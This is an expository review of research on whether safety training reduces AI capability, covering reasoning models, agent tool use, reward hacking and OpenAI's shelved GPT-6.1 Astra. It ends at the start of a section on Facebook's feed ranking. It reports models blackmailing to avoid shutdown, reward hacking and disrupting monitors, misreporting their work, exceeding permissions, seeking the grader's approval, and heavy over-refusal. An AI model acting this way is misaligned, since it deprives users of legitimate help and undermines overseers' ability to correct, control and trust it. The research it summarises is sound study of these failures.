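Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Learning to do this can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so developers often add more afterwards. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues measured how much this added training reduces general ability. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of the harmful prompts they tested, and fine-tuned it to imitate safe answers from one of two datasets.

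The first dataset, SafeChain, contains long, worked-out reasoning. Training on it cut the share of harmful answers to 31%, but the model's average on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3%. The other dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful request with the same short thought and a refusal. Training on it cut harmful answers to less than 1%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, perhaps because the model learned to stop reasoning early on every kind of question, including mathematics.

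### Imitating safe answers or earning a reward

Huang and colleagues used both of their datasets for imitation training. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same harmful prompts, taken from a small dataset called STAR-1. In the imitation runs, the model learned to copy STAR-1's answers. In the reinforcement learning runs, it wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them. That reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the most accurate at scoring refusals on RewardBench 2.

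The table gives the percentage of risky requests each model refused on AIR-Bench, a safety test covering 314 kinds of risk. It also gives each model's average score on four reasoning tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (general mathematics), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: refusals | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: refusals | Reasoning |
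|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 54.5 | 40 | 67.7 |
| Imitation, R2D-R1 data | 41 | 50.6 | 43 | 59.9 |
| Imitation, SafeChain data | 25 | 52.7 | 29 | 64.7 |
| Imitation, STAR-1 data | 59 | 54.5 | 51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 55.9 | 58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result in every column, but training the model to imitate STAR-1's answers also reduced general ability by almost nothing. The choice of dataset affected reasoning more than the choice of method did. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, which also supplied the training data for the DeepSeek model in the table, so they probably resembled what that model would have written. When Jia and colleagues applied the same data to Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture, its score on another safety test rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model.

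The gains in reasoning are too small to show that safety training makes models smarter. The largest was Qwen3-8B's 3.5 points on AIME 2025, or about one problem out of 30. The same model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 59.5 to 58.3.

Jia and colleagues looked for a cause in words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a reasoning model often changes course. They measured how uncertain the model was about its next word at these points. On AIME problems, it was 3.12 bits before safety training, 2.73 after imitation and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They concluded that imitation narrows the model's search for solutions. But the narrower search did no visible harm on AIME 2024, where the model that had imitated STAR-1 scored 46.9, compared with 46.3 before safety training.

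A more serious limitation is that the table would not show whether reinforcement learning made the models refuse too much. AIR-Bench, the source of the safety scores, counts refusals of risky requests, and the study includes no test of harmless requests that sound risky.

### SAVeR² and the cost in false refusals

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to prevent safety training from reducing general ability by training reasoning models on safety and reasoning problems together. The rewards for mathematics and code came from known answers and unit tests. The paper also calls its safety rewards verifiable, but they are closer to a reward model's scores than to unit-test results, because GPT-4o assigns them by judging whether the model recognised the danger, avoided harmful content, kept its answer consistent with its reasoning and offered useful alternatives.

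At each training step, the researchers calculate the change to the model that would most improve safety, $g_s$, and the change that would most improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two point partly in opposite directions, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$. The safety change would lower the first number, which reasoning needs raised, so the correction removes that part and leaves $(0, 1)$. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected change never lowers the reasoning reward, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step size. The guarantee applies only to the reasoning problems in the training data. The method also favours problems that conflict least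 with safety, which may leave the skills most at risk less protected.

The next table shows average scores before and after the training. The safety average covers eight scores, including resistance to jailbreaks and the safety of the model's reasoning. The general average covers two mathematics tests, two coding tests and the knowledge test MMLU.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Safety | General ability |
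|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.3 → 73.8 |

(For the 14B model before training, the paper gives a safety average of 65.8, but its eight scores average 60.8.)

The average loss in general ability was close to zero, but the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, the harder of the two coding tests, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Without the correction, that score was 32.5, and the model's MATH-500 score was 90.6 instead of 93.1, so the correction helped on both tests but did not eliminate the loss in coding. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

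The model's handling of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones worsened much more. The 7B model wrongly refused an average of 5% of them across three tests before the training and 48% afterwards. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training data, false refusals fell to 22%, but the average of two safety scores also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1. The 7B model in the main results has the same two safety scores as the version that refused 48%, so its near-zero loss in mathematics, code and knowledge came with a large loss of usefulness.

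### Turning up the strength of alignment

A single before-and-after comparison shows the tax at only one strength of training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, describe a way to vary the strength after training has finished. They added one layer to a language model and trained it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The combined model calculates scores for each possible next word twice, once with the new layer and once without it, and blends them:

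$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as it did before preference training, and at $\lambda = 1$ it behaves as trained. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond what the model learned directly. Raising $\lambda$ has about the same effect as retraining with the drift penalty $\beta$ divided by $\lambda$.

The table compares TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

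| Strength $\lambda$ | Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.37 | 82.22 | 54.29 | 57.01 |
| 0.5 | 57.26 | 77.75 | 54.83 | 60.05 |
| 1 | 58.44 | 72.71 | 56.90 | 60.65 |
| 1.5 | 59.59 | 68.99 | 59.98 | 57.92 |
| 2 | 61.05 | 65.50 | 61.07 | 54.74 |

At full strength, Qwen gained 4.7 points on TruthfulQA but lost 16.7 on GSM8K. Its GSM8K loss was already 9.5 points at the strength it was trained for. Llama improved on both tests at that strength and fell below its original GSM8K score only at $\lambda = 2$. At the trained strength, the same method and the same kind of data therefore lowered one model's GSM8K score and raised the other's. Qwen may have lost more because it began with a much higher GSM8K score. Knowledge suffered less than arithmetic. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, Qwen's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points and Llama's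 rose slightly.

Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that TruthfulQA scores usually rise with general capability. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose while its arithmetic got worse, so a gain in general capability cannot easily explain the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also traced much of one loss to the preference data, which contained only single exchanges. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 2, Qwen's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 to 5.58 out of 10. When the researchers gave the model another round of training on longer conversations before the preference training, its second-turn score at $\lambda = 2$ was 7.06.

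### Does training for capability weaken safety?

A trade-off could also run the other way, with training on mathematics or code wearing away a model's refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that verifiable rewards need not have this effect. They treat a model as choosing among possible lines of reasoning, each with some chance of reaching the right answer and some chance of being safe. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the probability of each line by a weight $w$ that grows with its chance of success. If $s$ is a line's chance of being safe, the average change in safety is

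$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated for the original model. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Suppose half of the lines succeed, and training gives each of them three times the weight of a failing line. If 90% of the lines in each half are safe, the overall figure stays at 90%. If 80% of successful lines and all failing ones are safe, it drops from 90% to 85%.

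The formula describes a policy that can adjust its answer to each prompt separately. In a real network, training on algebra can also change how the model answers questions about explosives, so the theory cannot replace testing the trained model.

Cho and colleagues took six models trained with verifiable rewards and two trained to imitate reasoning, and compared each with the model it started from. Across five sets of harmful prompts, verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, while imitation raised it by 24.8 points. The effect varied by starting model. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five sets.

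| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, first run | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, second run | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
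| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that answered most harmful prompts before the training, so it had little safety to lose. The models labelled "Instruct" had already been trained further to act as assistants, and all three runs that started from them ended with a higher rate of harmful answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by almost six points on a set of 1,000 prompts, which sampling error would not easily explain, but it barely changed on the four smaller sets. Verifiable rewards did far less damage to safety than imitation, but these figures do not show that they have no effect on it. The comparison is also rough, because other groups had trained the two imitation models on different data.

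### OpenAI's training in beneficial traits

The best evidence that safety training can leave capability intact comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a realistic training mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for good conduct. They compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, on the standard mix alone, so extra training cannot explain a difference between the two.

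A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 subject areas. The traits include truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown). In an engineering conversation, the model responding might have to plan a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the researchers asked for cases where neither a blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough.

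On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests, on topics including deception, cheating on tasks and health advice, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 significant improvements and three significant declines. The mean gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that drew on real users' conversations.

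General ability did not fall on any of the four tests that they report.

| Test | Baseline | With beneficial traits | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

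The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, and the other two could be chance.

To find out whether the conversations or the rewards had improved behaviour, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, whereas the model rewarded for the traits was significantly better on seven. The published results for the helpfulness-rewarded model do not include GPQA or SWE-Bench Pro, so it is unclear whether rewarding the traits or using more varied conversations raised the capability scores.

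The effects spread between subjects. A model that received only health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. One of these tests gives the model coding problems that cannot be solved honestly and checks whether it cheats. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a summary on OpenAI's research blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that this spread initially surprised them and partly inspired the work.

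The trained model was also harder to push into giving bad medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a careless medical adviser and tested them on health questions. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions. It also held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, but there they compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

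Refusals account for part of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When the researchers kept only the cases that both models answered, scores rose on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. The average gain was 0.061 on the 13 tests that don't use the same kind of conversation as the training. The gain was 0.002 on a test of scheming, and the trained model did very slightly worse on a test of deceptive reasoning. When refusals are included, much of its improvement on these two tests seems to have come from refusing more often.

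### The case for a negative tax

If results like OpenAI's hold up, there is less reason to worry that developers will avoid alignment because it makes models less capable. A method that improves both conduct and capability more than meets Leike and colleagues' demand that alignment should have no drawbacks, and it gives even a developer with no interest in safety a reason to adopt it.

Safety and general ability may also improve together, because many safety failures are failures at the task itself. A model that cheats on a coding test has not fixed the program. One that states a guess as fact misleads both its overseer and its customer, and a habit of checking assumptions helps with science questions as well as medical advice. Christiano distinguishes doing what a person intends from doing whatever they will rate highly. To the extent that trait training moves a model towards the former,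 it should raise scores on tests that check the actual result.

The strongest objection is that OpenAI's intervention trained general competence as well as safety. The 15 traits it trained include being useful in a short answer, taking initiative on an unclear task, and considering more options before choosing one, and its subject areas include mathematics and engineering. A training set about refusing dangerous requests would have no such content. The experiment also does not separate the traits that improved coding from those that improved honesty.

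Another difficulty is that the intervals in OpenAI's table cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Two reinforcement learning runs on the same data can end with different scores. Repeating the comparison several times would show whether a five-point gain on GPQA is unusual.

The software engineering result may also be unreliable, because OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Tasks that accept wrong solutions, or depend on details missing from their instructions, could favour one model for reasons unrelated to skill, although tasks that reject every solution lower both models' scores equally and cannot create a gap between them.

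A model could reliably improve on all four tests and still become less useful to some customers in a way the tests don't measure. Some requests, such as finding weaknesses in a computer network, are valuable to the customer but risky to others. A safer model will refuse more of them, and the customer may go elsewhere. Competition mathematics contains no such conflict, so a model can improve at it while refusing more of these requests.

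### Why some studies find a cost

These experiments differ partly in whether the model also continues training on general tasks. InstructGPT lost less general ability when it continued to train on ordinary text, and OpenAI's later model used the standard mix for 95% of its training. In SAVeR², leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 3.6.

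Practice cannot be the whole explanation, because Jia and colleagues' reinforcement learning used only safety prompts and barely reduced general ability. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has written itself, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from its original behaviour. Imitation can force it to copy text it would never have produced. That would explain why imitating DirectRefusal's abrupt thoughts was so damaging while imitating STAR-1 did almost no damage. Cho and colleagues' results on capability training fit the same pattern, since learning mathematics by imitation damaged safety much more than learning it from verifiable rewards.

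The strength of the training also matters, but there is no common scale for it. Llama's GSM8K score rose at the strength where Qwen had already lost almost ten points. A developer who finds no loss of general ability in one model therefore still has to test the next one.

The choice of baseline can also turn a small measured loss in ability into a gain, or the reverse. Most of these studies compare a model with its own earlier state, which shows whether the training did harm. OpenAI's comparison is with what the same computing power could have achieved if used differently, which is closer to the decision a developer faces, but the result depends on how good that alternative was. If the last 5% of the standard mix was adding little, almost any fresh material might have beaten it.

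The measured loss in general ability probably depends most on the choice of tests. The 7B model lost less than one point on Sun and colleagues' five tests of general ability, but its false refusals rose by 43 points.

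## Safety training in chat and in agent tasks

Developers have taught language models to refuse mostly through conversation, where a refusal is a piece of text. An agent also looks up records, sends messages, moves money and runs code. Knowledge and programming skill are useful in both settings, so if safety training worked only in conversation, a model acting as an agent would still be capable but would be less safe than in conversation.

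### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put 384 harmful requests to five openly available models, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools could do things like change a student's grade or retrieve a patient's record. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The table gives percentages, and its last column is derived from the paper's overall rates of unsafe calls.

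| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat, so its refusals partly carried over to tool use. Qwen's refusals in chat barely predicted what it would do with tools. Command R's low rates are weak evidence of safety, because it used tools less often even on harmless requests (40%, compared with 83% for Llama). It used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference between chat and tool use, because the versions with tools named the tools to use.

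Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction associated with refusal:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe calls. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the activity level identified the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped using tools rather than because it used them more safely. The weaker refusal signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

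Commercial models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on forbidden requests in six regulated fields. With a neutral system prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models attempted no forbidden call only 11% to 24% of the time.

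Sometimes a model refused a request in writing but attempted the forbidden tool call in the same run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a written refusal, and in 211 of them (79%) it had already attempted a forbidden call. For Claude the figure was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's last message, so in some runs the model may have opened the records and then decided not to share them. In other runs, GPT-5.2 blacked out personal details in its written reply while passing the real ones to a tool, which a later decision not to share doesn't explain.

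A reminder in the system prompt to check authorisation before using tools raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73%, and it helped the other five models too. The models were therefore already capable of much of this caution but did not exercise it by default.

Both studies tested finished models, which developers had trained in different and mostly undisclosed ways. The results show a gap between what the models said and what they did, but not how much of it is due to RLHF.

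### Claude's chat training and the blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they could reach their goals by unethical means. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chat, which included no agent tasks that used tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for conversation.

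They also considered whether the safety training had rewarded misbehaviour by mistake, or whether capability training had caused it. They rejected both explanations, partly because misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the fall is weak evidence about the effects of capability training.

The next table shows how several kinds of added training changed Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

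| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples of an agent behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, using a language model to filter out bad conduct. This had surprisingly little effect. The results were even worse when they instead selected examples with the reward model from their RLHF training. They think this reward model judged conduct poorly in such settings. Agent-RewardBench found a similar weakness in general models used to judge an agent's steps.

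Examples worked much better when the model explained why it was acting as it did. The most efficient data contained no agent tasks. It consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave careful advice. Claude then revised its answers to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

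Chat training can make an agent safer. In OpenAI's beneficial-trait study, training on health conversations reduced cheating on coding problems. Claude 4's original chat training probably failed more because of its content than because of its format.

Two other remedies helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the chat tasks used in reinforcement learning, and this produced a small but significant improvement on the tests even though the tools were of no use for those tasks. They also trained a model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

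A low rate of misbehaviour on these tests can still be misleading about how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training used the broader methods. In later work, Anthropic researchers simulated a wider range of deployments and still found harmful behaviour by agents. The experiments also do not show how the remedies affected Claude's skill at agent tasks.

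*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. A model can learn to recognise a dangerous recipe from its contents, but whether an agent may delete a record depends on what the user has authorised, which may not appear in the text the model sees. According to the paper, training agents to refuse makes them fail at ordinary multi-step tasks and still leaves them open to attack. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing those limits with separate software.

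Training nearly eliminated blackmail in tests of Claude, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. But blackmail is wrong whatever the user has authorised, whereas opening a patient's record may be right for one user and forbidden for another. Controls outside the model look more promising when the right action depends on authorisation. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, the share of answers containing personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral prompt, although the models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

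### Misbehaviour learned from coding tasks

Training for capability can also introduce new problems. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to exploit loopholes in the company's coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders cannot examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and described it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

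The researchers trained four models on programming problems with verifiable rewards, but planted three loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

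The table gives misbehaviour rates, in percent, for the Olmo models that learned about the loopholes from documents. It covers four of the six tests, and the averages imply that the rates on the other two were close to zero.

| Training run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
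| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

The models gave few bad answers to questions. They misbehaved mainly in scenarios where they could do harm, so a developer who only asked questions would have missed most of the misbehaviour.

The effect was inconsistent, however. The researchers compared each model with a version given the same training on problems without loopholes. Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more overall than its comparison model, but the difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo because its comparison model had also got somewhat worse. When the researchers combined the documents with the descriptive prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than its comparison model. The documents alone also made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning, which the original study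 had not found.

Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting loopholes is acceptable, so that it does not learn to break rules when it cheats. The results were less clear than in the original study, and models trained with such prompts had the highest rates on the monitor and colleague tests. The replication did not include RLHF on chat, so it cannot show whether that training would have improved the models' answers while leaving their actions unchanged.

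### Harm that the request does not mention

An agent can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything bad. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OOD-MMSafe*, tested whether models notice such dangers, using 455 pairs of an image and an innocent request. The danger lies in what would happen if the user followed the answer. An example would be a user who asks how to warm up a room faster and attaches a photo showing a charcoal grill indoors. The researchers also tested a version with the requests rewritten to be openly malicious, and another that kept the innocent requests but gave the model a written safety policy.

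The table shows how often models failed to notice the danger at all, in percent.

| Model | Innocent request | Malicious request | Innocent request with safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 0.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.3 | 54.5 | 60.9 |

Every model did much worse when the request was innocent. This is partly because the researchers kept innocent requests that leading models had failed when they built the test. But the large improvement with a written policy shows that many models could recognise these dangers when told what to look for.

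To see what preference training contributes, the researchers trained small models on the safety dataset BeaverTails-V using direct preference optimisation, which the paper treats as a form of RLHF. LLaVA's failure rate fell by 38.9 percentage points on malicious requests and by 14.1 points on innocent ones. Because it had started with a higher failure rate on innocent requests, the relative difference was larger, with training removing about 71% of its failures on malicious requests and about 15% on innocent ones.

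For the more capable Qwen3-VL-4B, training on BeaverTails-V raised failures on innocent requests from 67.5% to 78.7%, but the paper's text gives a loss of only 1.5 points, which matches its result for SPA-VL, another preference dataset. Wen and colleagues think a capable model can surpass its preference data and then learn the format of the preferred answers instead of their reasoning.

They designed a method called CASPO that combines a reward model's score for the whole answer with a signal for each word. The signal compares how likely the model is to write the word with and without the safety policy $\mathcal C$ in front of it:

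$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathcal C) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the next word and $s_t$ is everything before it. If an answer earns a high reward, training gives extra credit to the words that the policy made more likely. With this method, Qwen3-VL-4B failed to detect the danger in only 5.7% of cases.

The comparison with preference training is not quite fair, because CASPO's training also included 1,583 examples about hidden consequences. When models were trained on the same examples using only the reward model's score, failures fell to 28.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and from 82.6% to 10.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So reward modelling can teach a model to anticipate harm, at least when its training includes such examples. All these tests required a single answer about an image, so they do not show whether an agent would remain as careful over a long task.

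### Serving the user or the grader

A model may also behave well only because it expects a reward. Christiano and Ngo disagreed about whether training would teach models to follow people's intentions or to seek high ratings, and ordinary tests cannot distinguish these outcomes. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method for doing so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They change what a model believes its grader rewards and observe whether its behaviour changes.

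Simply telling the model what the grader wants would not work well, because it might not believe the claim. Instead, the researchers train two copies of it on artificial news articles, textbooks and research papers. One copy reads that graders reward a certain style of programming and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. If $f$ is the style, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority, the measure is

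$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only that graders like a style might assume that users like it too, and change its style to please users.

The researchers applied the method at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. In the published charts, the gap grows from the early stages to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority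 in general.

The same pattern appeared on two tests of honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then cannot finish its programming task without that tool. In the other, it suffers a penalty unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. For these tests, the documents claimed either that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. Which claim the documents made had little effect on the model from early in training but a large effect on the model from late in training.

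The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. Training a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit loopholes raised its average gap in one programming style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly. Models trained to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership showed the largest gap for the authority they had learned to please.

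These results support Christiano's concern that training can produce a model that aims for a high rating. They also partly fit Ngo's expectation that following instructions would come first, since the gap was small early on. But the test covers only one training run, which included no safety training, so it does not show how the finished o3 behaves or whether RLHF would have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training might only change what the model believes the grader wants, in which case the model could stop behaving well when it thinks nobody is grading it.

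### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it behaved as an agent. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it exceeded its permissions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had fallen short in both respects.

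According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become more reliable at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while letting it overcome obstacles. An agent is more useful if it tries another method when a tool fails, but sometimes it tries a method that nobody has authorised.

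Astra is a clear example of capability improving from one model to the next while safety worsened. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* mentions two unnamed safety evaluations on which the new model did worse, but no scores are public. The decline doesn't show that reward modelling works worse for safety, because OpenAI has not published how training changed between the two models. The new model may have had less safety training, or the same amount may have had less effect on a more persistent agent.

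Cancelling the release also had a commercial cost, of the kind Leike describes as a delay caused by alignment. OpenAI intends to keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problem and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If OpenAI publishes results from before and after that training, they will be better evidence of how well the technique works than the cancellation is.

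## Facebook's test of ranking posts by social value

Social media companies had to choose between safety and commercial success before anyone was selling AI agents. A news feed has more posts than anyone will read, so software decides which ones come first. Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, how likely a user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. In 2020, Facebook tested a ranking that also predicted whether users would consider a post bad for the world.

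### Posts that users called bad for the world

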